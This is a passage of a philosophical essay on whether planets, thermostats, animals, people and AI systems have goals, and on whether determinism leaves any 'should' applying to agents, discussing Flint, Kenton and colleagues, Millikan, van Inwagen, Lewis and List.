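I think Taylor's objection to the broad definition of purpose is right. Mars always stands in some relation to the Sun, and we can call any position a final condition if we stop watching when Mars gets there. His objection is weaker against the narrower definition, which requires the margin of error to control the behaviour. But the narrower definition has a problem when the goal doesn't exist, because it relies on signals from the goal. If Maria goes to the station to catch a train that the railway has cancelled, there is no train to send her signals. To cover her case, we have to measure the error against something in her mind, such as her idea of the train.

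### Pushing a thermostat and a planet

We can see the difference that feedback makes by disturbing two systems and watching what happens. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees controls the heating and cooling so as to close half the remaining gap at each step. (A real one just switches on and off, but the principle is the same.) If *T* is the temperature, the next temperature is

*T* + ½(20 − *T*).

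Starting at 12 degrees, the room goes to 16, 18 and then 19. If someone heats it to 30, it goes to 25, 22.5 and then 21.25. Each step halves any disturbance that remains.

Now take a planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* and give it a push that raises its speed by 1%. The size of an orbit is its semi-major axis, *a*, which is half its longest diameter. It depends on the planet's speed *v* and distance *r* from the Sun:

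*v*² = *GM*(2/*r* − 1/*a*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the Sun. On the circular orbit *a* = *r*, so *v*² = *GM*/*r*. The push multiplies *v*² by 1.01² = 1.0201. Therefore

*r*/*a* = 2 − 1.0201 = 0.9799, and *a* ≈ 1.0205*r*.

The new orbit is about 2% larger, and the planet's year is about 3% longer. Once a year, the planet returns to the place where it received the push, moving 1% faster than it used to there, and repeats the larger orbit.

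| | Before the push | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with thermostat | 20 degrees | 30 degrees | 25, 22.5, 21.25, … |
| Planet's semi-major axis | *r* | 1.0205*r* | 1.0205*r*, 1.0205*r*, … |

Barta could reply that gravity does pull a planet back. If we push it directly away from the Sun at 1% of its orbital speed, its distance will swing forever between about 1% more and 1% less than before. This looks like a thermostat that overcorrects. If the thermostat corrected by twice the gap instead of half of it, the room would go from 12 degrees to 28, back to 12, and so on. But the room's temperature swings around 20 degrees however we disturb it, whereas the midpoint of the planet's swing depends on the push. After the forward push, the midpoint is about 2% farther from the Sun than the original distance, so there is no fixed distance that the planet keeps overshooting.

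This is a real difference between a thermostat and a planet, but it isn't enough to make something an agent. A cold drink in a room at 20 degrees may also go from 12 degrees to 16, 18 and 19, because how fast it warms depends on the gap between its temperature and the room's. If we heat it to 30, it cools back down. Rosenblueth and colleagues would exclude the drink because they count only active behaviour as purposeful, and the drink isn't the source of its own energy. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the air supplies the energy. A gull that soars to its nest surely has a purpose, so the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test.

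### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) counts systems like the drink as optimizing systems. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, so we don't have to decide which part is doing the optimizing.

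Flint gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2), which reduces the quantity (*x*² − 2)². A guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and then rises slowly towards 1.414. If we change the guess to 3 while the program is running, it comes down to the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or go wrong after such a change. Flint says the basin includes every number that the computer can represent. That basin is too large, since a guess of −1 leads to −1.414 and a guess of 100 gets further from the answer at every step. But Flint also says that every basin has an edge.

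A team building a house also has a goal on this view, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't have a goal, because moving a ball while they are rolling changes where they come to rest. Satellites and the Earth don't have one either, because they would stay in their new orbits after a push.

Flint later gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into and returns to when disturbed. This contradicts the earlier verdict, which is correct. A pendulum clock is a better example. If we nudge the pendulum, the clockwork restores its usual swing, but it doesn't correct the time if we put the hands forward an hour.

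A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we place it and rolls back if we push it. Flint accepts this but calls it a weak case. If we put a fence across the slope, the ball stops there, whereas a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Barta had noticed the same limit when he said that water flows downhill but won't jump out of a basin to get further down. Flint considers the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot a matter of degree, because the second system can cope with more kinds of disturbance. He thinks another feature of the robot may be closer to agency. Changing a few bits in its memory would make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead, but no tiny change to the ball would make the ball roll somewhere else.

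*Defining optimization*, an online essay, calls cases like this "boring optimization" and says that most definitions will include them. People may usually be interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, but that doesn't tell us whether the ball has a goal. The ball can be some distance from its target, but it can't respond to that distance in the wrong way. If it comes to rest in a hollow halfway down, it has reached its target, because Flint's target set includes every local low point. If it leaves the valley altogether, the system has "died", in Flint's terms.

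One reader of Flint's work thought its account of agency left out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball reaches the bottom of a slope only in worlds where things roll downhill.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent in *Discovering Agents* (2022) as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

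The researchers illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it steps left, its chance is 0.30. We then change how the world works and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials.

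| Change | Chance of cheese after stepping right | After stepping left | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The mouse lands on either side at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

If the mouse changes its step in the second and third cases, it is sensitive to the effects of what it does. We can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If we deliver the cheese regardless of where the mouse is, and it stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In the last case, where its steps make no difference, the mouse should stop responding to the cheese as well. If it didn't, it would be changing its step for some other reason.

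Kenton and colleagues think this improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well goals and reactive rules predict a path. That method relies only on what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. It also needs fairly complicated behaviour, and a single choice between left and right is too simple.

We can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to a planet, though they don't do so themselves. If Mars began to repel asteroids instead of attracting them, it would still respond to the Sun's pull as it does now. How Mars responds to a pull doesn't depend on what its motion brings about.

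Mars and Jupiter pull on each other, so if Mars had a different effect on Jupiter, Jupiter would move differently, and Mars would eventually follow a slightly different path. It seems natural to say that this isn't adaptation, because only the input to Mars has changed, not its policy. But we could say the same about Maria. If her policy is a complete rule for every possible history, it already includes what she will do if she hears that the bus has a new route. Hearing this gives her a new input but doesn't change the rule. In this sense of "policy", no deterministic system ever changes its policy.

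Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by separating two timescales. The mouse's policy is its rule for a single trial, and the mouse can change that rule through what it learns between trials. This works, but someone has to decide what counts as a trial. They also prove that the method never classifies a non-agent as an agent, but the proof assumes that only decisions adapt in this way, so it can't settle a disputed case like the loop between Mars and Jupiter.

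*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition but requires a system to adapt in ways that maintain or improve its performance towards an objective. The mouse meets this requirement because, after the cheese moves, it can still get the cheese 70% of the time by stepping left. When the loop through Jupiter alters the path of Mars, the new path doesn't preserve anything the old one achieved, unless we again invent trivial goals.

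### Thermostats and trained programs

The thermostat, Dennett's borderline case, fails this test. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler without changing the thermostat. When the room is at 12 degrees, the thermostat signals for a 4-degree rise, but the cooler lowers the temperature by 4 degrees instead. The temperature then falls from 8 degrees to 2, and then to −7. The thermostat can correct the temperature, but it can't change how it does so. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired it differently. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

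Kenton and colleagues treat machine learning in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Suppose engineers train a program to steer the warehouse robot and, halfway through, swap the wires to its left and right wheels. The robot will drive badly for a while, then learn to steer again. But if they swap the wires after they have finished training and frozen the program, the robot will turn left whenever it needs to go right. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained program generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

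However, freezing a program doesn't always make its behaviour rigid. Miehling and colleagues point out that a language model can adjust to what it reads in a conversation while its parameters stay fixed. If someone tells it that two buttons have changed places, it may press the right one. The researchers rate language models above thermostats, which don't adapt, and below people, who can recognise that their whole approach is wrong and try another.

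But all this concerns the means to a goal. Miehling and colleagues distinguish systems that find their own way to a goal from systems that also generate their own goals, and their definition requires only the first ability. The mouse wants the cheese for itself, while the robot carries parcels because a company wants them delivered.

### Where the standard comes from

Suppose a factory mislabels a thermostat, so that it keeps the room at 15 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It works perfectly as a feedback system with a target of 15 degrees, because it returns there after every disturbance. But any buyer would call it faulty. The feedback account can't explain why, because it identifies the target by where the system settles. This is a milder form of the problem with Barta's planet, since the system can now be wrong temporarily, but not once it has settled.

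The thermostat's standard seems to belong to the people who make and use it. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, go further and argue that a target such as 20 degrees presupposes an objective scale, which people establish by agreement and no system can determine for itself. But a standard does not seem to require a scale. The number 37 depends on Celsius, but human bodies kept themselves at that temperature before anyone had a thermometer. If a body can have a standard of its own, that standard has to come from something other than a scale or a designer.

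In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because they pump blood, so that is their function. He similarly proposed that behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. Wright's account gives the right answer about the mislabelled thermostat, which is on the wall because people expect it to keep the room at the temperature on the dial.

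Wright's account of functions is a little too broad, though. Early in the history of the solar system, many bodies with crossing paths collided or flew off into space. Mars is still in its orbit partly because that orbit keeps clear of the other planets. By Wright's formula, the orbit would have the function of avoiding collisions.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a stricter version in the 1980s. In her account, only a copy of earlier things has a basic function of this kind, and its function is whatever those earlier things did that led to further copies. Today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. A deformed heart that has never pumped properly still has the function of pumping, so it is failing at something. Mars isn't a copy of earlier planets, so its orbit has no such function. The account works even if evolution is as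 deterministic as an orbit, because it depends only on what happened in the past.

A trained program also has something like a selection history, because training kept the settings that led to reward. So when engineers freeze the program and swap the robot's wires, we can say the program is failing to do what training selected it for, even though it can no longer adapt.

If functions depend on history, as this account holds, two physically identical things can have different functions. Millikan accepted that an exact double of a person, formed by chance, would at first have no beliefs or intentions. An accidental double of Maria would walk to the station, look at the departure board and run for the train just as Maria does. But she would not yet intend to catch any particular train, so the account implies that she couldn't get on the wrong one, which is hard to believe.

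### Standards that come from staying alive

Another approach bases the standard on what a system must do to continue existing. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed it in their 2009 paper *Defining Agency*. They argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and act according to its own norms, which come from the conditions under which it can survive.

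A bacterium swims towards sugar. If it goes the wrong way for long enough, it runs out of energy and falls apart. So some directions are better than others for the bacterium itself, whatever its ancestors did. By contrast, a thermostat doesn't fall apart when the room gets cold, and Mars would still be a planet in a larger orbit.

A candle flame is a harder case because it keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, and it goes out if either runs short. Defenders of the view can reply that the bacterium also regulates its dealings with its surroundings, since it turns more often when sugar gets scarcer, whereas the flame just burns whatever reaches it. I think this is a good reply, but it means that survival alone doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the flame. The bacterium differs because it corrects errors, and survival explains why they count as errors.

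The last part of this idea has been the hardest to make precise. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, studied simple model universes in which the same laws hold practically everywhere, and asked what could make only some regions agents. His thesis defines entities, perception and action, but not the pursuit of goals. His entities are patterns in which every part makes the other parts more probable. Soap bubbles also have this property, as he notes, and they hold together for a while without trying to.

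### Four levels of agency

Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: goal-directedness, goal-switching, goal-generating and what they call agent-determinism. They describe each level only briefly, but heating systems can illustrate the first two. An ordinary thermostat is directed at one temperature. If it has a timer that sets it to 20 degrees by day and 15 by night, it switches between two goals that its owner chose. At the third level, a system generates goals that nobody gave it. At the fourth, the agent's own laws help determine what it does. Ohmura and colleagues say that philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually have the fourth level in mind.

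Ohmura and colleagues also propose a mechanism for it. The lower level of their system uses feedback to reduce an error, and the upper level changes the equation that defines the error. For example, the system might contain two neural networks, *X* and *Y*, and the error might be the difference between applying *X* before *Y* and applying *Y* before *X*. The lower level adjusts the networks until the order makes no difference. The upper level can then replace the equation with another. Ohmura and colleagues argue that the upper level follows its own laws, so the lower-level laws alone don't determine what the system does, even though nothing violates the laws of physics. They identify the upper-level law with the "I" that starts an action.

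This is closer to ordinary determinism than it sounds. In a real machine, something physical has to store the choice of equation, and the laws of physics govern that too. The upper level is independent of the lower one only because the model excludes this storage from the lower level. A heating timer is independent of the room's temperature in much the same way, so this kind of independence isn't enough to make something an "I". Ohmura and colleagues also concede that it isn't yet fully clear how a system could determine meaningful goals from within. Their levels still help separate the different questions that "Does it have a goal?" combines.

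### From evaluation to reasons

Functions and survival can both support an evaluative "should". If Maria's heart beats irregularly, it should beat more steadily, and her doctor can say so without attributing any wishes to it. Similarly, it would be better for a bacterium's survival if it turned back towards the sugar. In both cases the standard belongs to the system, whereas Barta's opponents were only expressing their own opinion when they said that a planet heading for the Earth should turn the other way.

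It is less clear that either account supports a directive "should". A defender could say that the bacterium has a reason to turn round, in a minimal sense. But if functions or survival automatically gave people reasons, some of those reasons would be odd. Evolution probably favoured a taste for sugar because it led our ancestors to food, but it doesn't follow that Maria should have another slice of cake. Someone on hunger strike is doing badly by the standard of staying alive, but he may be doing what he should. When we say that Maria should visit her sick uncle, we don't mean that the visit would help her survive or that she evolved to make it.

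Unlike her heart, Maria can consider a standard and decide whether to accept it. She can notice that she hasn't visited her uncle, think that this was wrong, and change her plans for Sunday. This is also a kind of error correction, but she can recognise the error and revise the standard as well as her behaviour. An AI agent that books the wrong flight and changes the booking when its user complains is more like Maria than a thermostat is, although the standard it applies may still be the user's.

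So people who think that a goal requires error have a good reason to deny that Mars has one, and they can do so without denying that Maria is deterministic. But when we tell her that she should visit her uncle, we assume that she can. If the state of the world before her birth settled that she would stay away, some people will say that she can't, and that it makes no sense to hold her to the standard.

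## The view that determinism leaves no "should" for anyone

Someone can agree with Barta that "should" applies either to both planets and people or to neither, and conclude that it applies to neither. If the state of the world long before Maria's birth settled that she would stay at home on Sunday, then she can't visit her uncle that day, just as Mars can't leave its orbit. And if she can't visit him, it seems wrong to say that she should.

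The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines incompatibilism as the thesis that if determinism is true, we don't have free will. Compatibilists deny this. The view that determinism leaves no "should" goes further than incompatibilism, because one might think that people without free will still have obligations.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for incompatibilism comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), an introductory article, quotes the informal version from his 1983 book. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. It isn't up to us what happened before we were born or what the laws are, so our acts aren't up to us either.

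Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the formal version. Let "N *P*" mean that *P* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The argument uses two rules:

- Alpha: if *P* is necessarily true, then N *P*.
- Beta: if N *P* and N(if *P* then *Q*), then N *Q*.

Let *P*₀ describe the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, let *L* be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let *P* be the truth that Maria stays at home on Sunday.

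1. Necessarily, if *P*₀ and *L*, then *P*. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if *P*₀, then if *L* then *P*. (This rearranges step 1.)
3. N(if *P*₀, then if *L* then *P*). (From step 2, by alpha.)
4. N *P*₀. (Premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if *L* then *P*). (From steps 3 and 4, by beta.)
6. N *L*. (Premise: no one has a choice about the laws.)
7. N *P*. (From steps 5 and 6, by beta.)

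Since *P* could be any truth at all, the argument would show that no one ever has a choice about anything.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a mistake in this version in 1996. Alpha and beta together imply that if no one has a choice about either of two truths, no one has a choice about their conjunction. But suppose Maria doesn't toss a coin, although she could. She has no choice about whether it fails to land heads, because she can't make it land heads, and the same goes for tails. Yet she does have a choice about whether it fails to land either heads or tails, since she could toss it. As alpha is hard to deny, beta must be wrong.

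Van Inwagen responded by changing the definition. He now calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, if she did it, that truth might be false. If Maria had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so the truth that it didn't land heads isn't untouchable, and the counterexample fails.

Van Inwagen was less confident of the revised rule than he had once been of the original, but Hausmann argues that it follows from the standard logic of "if" sentences about what would happen. Under the rule, if *P* would still be true whatever anyone did, and so would "if *P* then *Q*", then *Q* would still be true whatever anyone did. If Hausmann is right, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept the rule and deny that the remote past and the laws would both be the same whatever anyone did. Hausmann leaves open whether they would be.

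### "Ought" implies "can"

We need the principle that "ought" implies "can" to get from the consequence argument to a conclusion about "should". Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* illustrates the principle with Jones, who is lost in the woods. You suggest that he should use the map on his phone, and someone points out that the battery is flat. It would be absurd to insist that he should use the map anyway.

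Jones still has a general ability to use the map, just as a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room. The "can" in the principle requires more. Schwarz thinks that when we say someone ought to do something, we assume that everything she needs is in place and that it is entirely up to her whether she does it. The consequence argument denies this. If the argument is sound and Maria isn't going to visit her uncle, she can't visit him, and it is false that she should.

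However, the principle still allows some "shoulds". Maria is going to stay at home, so she can, and the principle leaves open whether she should. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji argued in *Deontic Morality and Control* (2002) that obligation also requires the ability to do something else. It can't be wrong for Maria to do something she is unable to do, so "wrong" implies "can" just as "ought" does. If she ought to stay at home, it would be wrong for her not to, so she must be able not to. But the consequence argument implies that in a deterministic world she isn't able to do anything else. Haji concluded that if determinism rules out alternatives, nothing is obligatory, right or wrong.

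One might object to Haji's extra step with the kind of example Harry Frankfurt made famous. Suppose Maria repays a loan because she promised to. Unknown to her, a demon is watching her thoughts and would have made her repay it if she had shown any sign of keeping the money. She couldn't have avoided repaying it, yet it seems she did what she ought to have done. Haji accepted that someone in this position may deserve praise or blame, but denied that the act was obligatory. His view is consistent, but it means giving up the natural thought that we praise Maria for doing what she ought to do.

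### How "should" reduces to "is"

We can reach a similar result from the meaning of "should". In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account, we start with the facts relevant to the conversation. We then take the possible worlds (complete ways things might go) that fit those facts and rank them by some standard. "Should *p*" is true if *p* holds in all the best of these worlds.

Suppose Maria's Sunday might go in one of three ways. The best is that she visits her uncle, the next best is that she phones him, and the worst is that she does neither. She will in fact do neither.

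| Relevant facts | What they leave open | What Maria should do |
|---|---|---|
| She is free, and the trains are running | Visiting, phoning or neither | Visit |
| She is free, but the railway has cancelled the trains | Phoning or neither | Phone |
| The complete physical state of the world on Saturday, and the laws | Neither | Neither |

In the last row, determinism leaves only one world open, so that world is the best one by any standard. "Should *p*" is then true if and only if *p* is true in that world, so "should *p*" reduces to "*p*". This applies to planets and people alike, so Mars should be wherever it is going to be, and Maria should do whatever she is going to do.

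This makes the parity claim true, but it means we could never use "should" to criticise anyone, because no one would ever fail to do what she should. Someone who believes the consequence argument might say that this trivial "should" still applies if determinism is true. Haji would say that even this isn't an obligation, because Maria had no alternative.

But Kratzer's account doesn't require us to count the complete physical state as a relevant fact. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, accepts that in one sense of "can", determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do, but he thinks decision theory uses a different sense. Roughly, he says that someone can do something if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to a decision that brought it about. For example, whether you turn left or right at a junction on a hike depends on your beliefs and desires, but if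 you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want.

The sceptic can reply that ignoring a fact doesn't make it go away. Maria can't catch a cancelled train even if we ignore the cancellation, and the sceptic can ask why ignoring the state of her brain should be any different. Schwarz's distinction suggests an answer. The cancelled trains would keep Maria from her uncle even if she decided to go, whereas the state of her brain keeps her at home by leading her to decide to stay. No state of Mars works by leading it to a decision. Whether this difference shows that Maria can go depends on whether "can" requires that she could have decided otherwise, given everything that came before.

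### Agents without a fixed future

The philosopher Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that determinism would rule out agents altogether. She holds that to act is to settle something, such as whether your arm goes up. If the past and the laws of nature had already determined whether it goes up, you could not settle it. A deterministic world might contain bodies that move exactly as ours do, but no one would be acting. She applies this argument to many animals as well as to people.

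Steward's claim would undermine every kind of directive "should", including the modest kind we apply to someone pursuing her own goals, because if there are no agents, there is no one to have reasons. But Steward thinks there are clearly agents, so she concludes that determinism is false, not that Maria is like Mars.

Schwarz agrees with her that we ordinarily think of actions as interventions from outside the causal order, but he doubts that anyone's actions really are. Suppose Jack is poor and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it doesn't follow that he should hire it because he would then be rich. When we consider his options, we ask what would follow from each, not what would have caused him to choose it.

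Schwarz thinks a sensible designer would build a robot that reasons this way. Its memory would list motor commands and the likely effects of each, but nothing about their causes. Otherwise it might choose a command because it preferred the past that would have led to that choice. Its commands would seem to the robot to have no cause, even though its circuits produced them. If people work roughly this way, Steward may have shown only how we have to think when we decide, not that the future is open.

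Indeterminism also raises a problem. Suppose a random event in Maria's brain settles whether she goes to see her uncle. The past no longer determines what she does, but it is hard to see how a random event gives her control over it. Schwarz observes that when we wonder what someone should do, we aren't wondering how a chance process should turn out. Steward would answer that an agent's settling what to do isn't a chance event, but then she needs to explain what else it is.

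### What Pereboom would keep

Derk Pereboom, another philosopher, doubts that we have the kind of free will that would make us deserve blame, whether our actions are determined or random. In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he allows that if Maria couldn't have visited her uncle, we may have to give up the "ought" that demands a particular act from her. But he thinks we can still use "ought" to recommend what would be good. When we tell her she ought to visit him, we may mean that a visit would be good, and we may hope that hearing this leads her to go next week.

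This evaluative "ought" is compatible with determinism because one world can be worse than another even if the better one was never going to happen. By itself, it doesn't distinguish people from planets, since it would also be good if an asteroid missed the Earth. But there is a point in telling Maria what would be good, because she may understand it, care about it and change her plans, even in a deterministic world. So even someone who accepts the consequence argument has a reason to tell people, but not planets, what would be good.

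Pereboom's "ought" may not give us everything we want. If Maria asks on Monday whether she did something wrong, telling her that a visit would have been good and that she might go next time doesn't answer her question. Pereboom would say this is the most we can truthfully tell her.

### Breaking a law in two senses

David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He distinguished between two claims that we might make about someone in a deterministic world:

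- Weak: she is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would be broken.
- Strong: she is able to break a law, because her act would itself be a violation or would cause one.

Lewis thought that if Maria had gone to see her uncle, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision. Then a tiny event contrary to our actual laws would have occurred, perhaps in a few of her neurons, and she would have decided to go. Walking to the station wouldn't have violated any law, and it wouldn't have caused the violation, which came first. So Lewis could say that Maria is able to visit her uncle without saying that she can work miracles. Making her train go faster than light would itself violate a law, so she would need the strong ability to do that.

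Lewis would answer the consequence argument with the corresponding distinction between two senses of "unavoidable". Šuster notes in *Arguing about Free Will* that this distinction is now the core of the main compatibilist reply. In the sense in which the weak ability is enough to make a law avoidable, the laws aren't unavoidable, and step 6 is false. Van Inwagen's untouchable truths are unavoidable in that sense, so Lewis would deny that the laws are untouchable.

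If a truth is avoidable only when someone has the strong ability to falsify it, then step 6 is true, because Maria can't break a law. Step 5 is also true, because to falsify "if *L* then *P*" she would have to visit her uncle while all the actual laws held, which she can't do. But on Lewis's account she can still visit him, which would falsify *P*. So step 7 is false even though steps 5 and 6 are true, and beta fails. Lewis would say the argument seems convincing only if we use one sense for the premises and the other for the rule.

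This reply is strong but defensive. Lewis assumed that people in a deterministic world can sometimes do otherwise, and showed that this doesn't commit him to saying they can work miracles. He didn't give a positive account of the ability in that paper. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action would require miracles, but argues that Lewis's own view of laws prevents him from ruling them out. Lewis thought that the laws are the generalisations in the best summary of everything that happens. That includes what we do, so it isn't obvious why we couldn't do something the actual laws forbid. Beebee thinks a broadly conditional account of abilities would solve the problem, though incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

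Lewis's account of what would have happened also faces the problem of the bet on the laws of nature. Schwarz points out that, by similar reasoning, someone who is nearly certain that a set of deterministic laws holds, and who wants only to tell the truth, should deny that it holds. One can accept Lewis's point about ability and still reject his account as a guide to what she should say.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

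The philosopher Christian List accepts that free will requires alternatives but argues that physical determinism doesn't take them away. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he points out that we can describe the same system at different levels. A fine-grained description of Maria covers every particle in her body and surroundings, while a psychological one covers what she believes, wants and does. Many fine-grained states can correspond to a single psychological state.

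In the simplest model of the idea, Maria is worried about her uncle on Sunday morning, but she is tired and hasn't made up her mind. The laws are deterministic, and either of two microstates, *a* and *b*, could realise this state of mind.

| Microstate | Psychological state | What Maria does next |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Worried, tired and undecided | Visits her uncle |
| *b* | Worried, tired and undecided | Stays at home |

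Only one future is possible given that Maria is in microstate *b*, but both futures are possible given only her psychological state. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the psychological level. He thinks that questions about what someone can do are about possibilities at the psychological level, so Maria could have visited her uncle.

*Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (Birch, 2020) examines List's formal version of this account, in which a future is open to Maria if it shares her psychological history up to now. Birch objects that this definition ignores the physical past, and the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists is about whether we may do that. So he thinks List has given a precise picture of compatibilism but not an argument for it.

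Birch also challenges List's claim that the consequence argument confuses two levels of description. He adds the principle that a future is open to Maria only if it is open at both levels. In our model, visiting her uncle requires microstate *a*, and Maria is in *b*, so this future isn't open to her. Birch then reconstructs van Inwagen's argument with one extra premise, that Maria can't change which psychological state goes with which physical state. It follows that she can't do otherwise.

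List can reject Birch's principle, as Birch acknowledges. List has said that the "can" we use about agents belongs only at the higher level. Birch responds that we often use it about physical events too, as when someone says he can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. This shows that we can combine the levels without talking nonsense, but not that a future has to be physically open before Maria can bring it about, which is the part of the principle List needs to deny.

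### Does the weather have alternatives too?

The same model seems to apply to things that don't make choices. Suppose a forecaster describes the weather by temperature, pressure and wind at a few hundred places. Many arrangements of air molecules fit that description, and some lead to rain tomorrow while others don't, so both outcomes are possible at the forecaster's level. Similarly, if we give an asteroid's position only to the nearest thousand kilometres, it may have one future in which it hits the Earth and another in which it misses.

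List accepts that any system we can describe at several levels can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. But having alternatives is only one of his three conditions for free will. The system must also be an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and desires, and it must have causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. The weather meets neither of these conditions. We explain why Maria stayed at home by saying that she had several options, considered them in the light of what she wanted and picked one, but we don't explain rain that way.

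This answer gives List a clear distinction between Maria and the weather, but the distinction doesn't come mainly from the two microstates, which gave both Maria and the weather two possible futures in the same way. In List's view, Maria's futures are alternatives for her because the best explanation of her behaviour treats them as options. He takes the explanation as evidence that she really has this capacity, whereas Dennett sometimes makes the success of the intentional stance part of what it is to be an agent.

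The model also fits less well with people who have made up their minds. List dislikes alcohol and never orders it in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he says he still has a choice each time. Yet if every microstate compatible with his preferences leads him to order a soft drink, his psychological state leaves only one future open, and the definition implies that he can't order wine. He could reply that a few unusual microstates would lead him to order wine, but it would be odd if his freedom depended on them. It seems better for him to appeal to how we explain choices, because even a predictable choice of lemonade over wine presupposes that wine was an option.

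A different problem arises when Maria is undecided. Whether she goes depends on whether she is in *a* or *b*, and nothing in her psychology explains the difference. From her point of view, this looks much like the random event that was a problem for Steward. List can reply that once Maria forms an intention, it controls whether she goes. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why she formed that intention and not the other.

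### Could an AI system qualify?

List applies the same conditions to AI systems but doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them. He rejects the argument that an AI system can't have free will because it runs on a deterministic algorithm, since he holds that a deterministic brain doesn't prevent a person from having free will.

Intentional agency requires states that play the role of beliefs and goals. One reason to doubt that language models have such states is that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users. List thinks it is largely an empirical question whether stable beliefs lie behind the answers. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time, including individual neurons that encoded coordinates.

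To judge whether a system has alternatives, List looks at how we explain what it did. After an accident, we may ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction instead of stopping. In asking this, we presuppose that the car had two options. We can then explain why it did one rather than the other by citing what it took to be in the road and what it was trying to do.

To test for causal control, we ask whether a system's high-level or low-level states better explain its actions. Suppose an AI agent books a flight for the wrong day because it misread the date. If it would have booked the right flight had it read the date correctly, and would make the same mistake in slightly different circumstances, then the misreading made the difference. A list of its processors' electrical states would include the cause, but also a great deal that didn't matter.

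List doesn't want these conditions to give free will to everything that optimises. We can describe a chess computer as considering the legal moves and picking the best, or as following a rule that takes each position to the next one. He thinks the second description does just as well without mentioning choice, and he says the same about a thermostat. So he disagrees with McCarthy, who ascribed a little free will to chess programs because they compare moves. List admits that stating the rule may require the program's ranking of positions, in which case we haven't really eliminated its goal.

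List suggests that explaining complicated systems without goals may be practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, and a better engineer might explain such a system without goals, as Dennett's Martians could explain us. List can reply that her success wouldn't remove a capacity the system really has. He would then need some way to show that the chess computer lacks this capacity, other than the fact that we can already explain the computer without goals.

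Some people object that most AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List answers that an agent can be inactive much of the time, like a hibernating animal, and that a drone might watch a coastline for months and respond to unforeseen threats. He doesn't require consciousness for free will either, but he thinks moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking. A system might therefore have real alternatives, and do badly by its own goals, without being a suitable target for blame.

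### The device that defeats predictions

The lamp that does the opposite of any prediction revealed to it may seem to show more directly that there are alternatives. In one version, described by Ismael, the lamp flashes either red or green.

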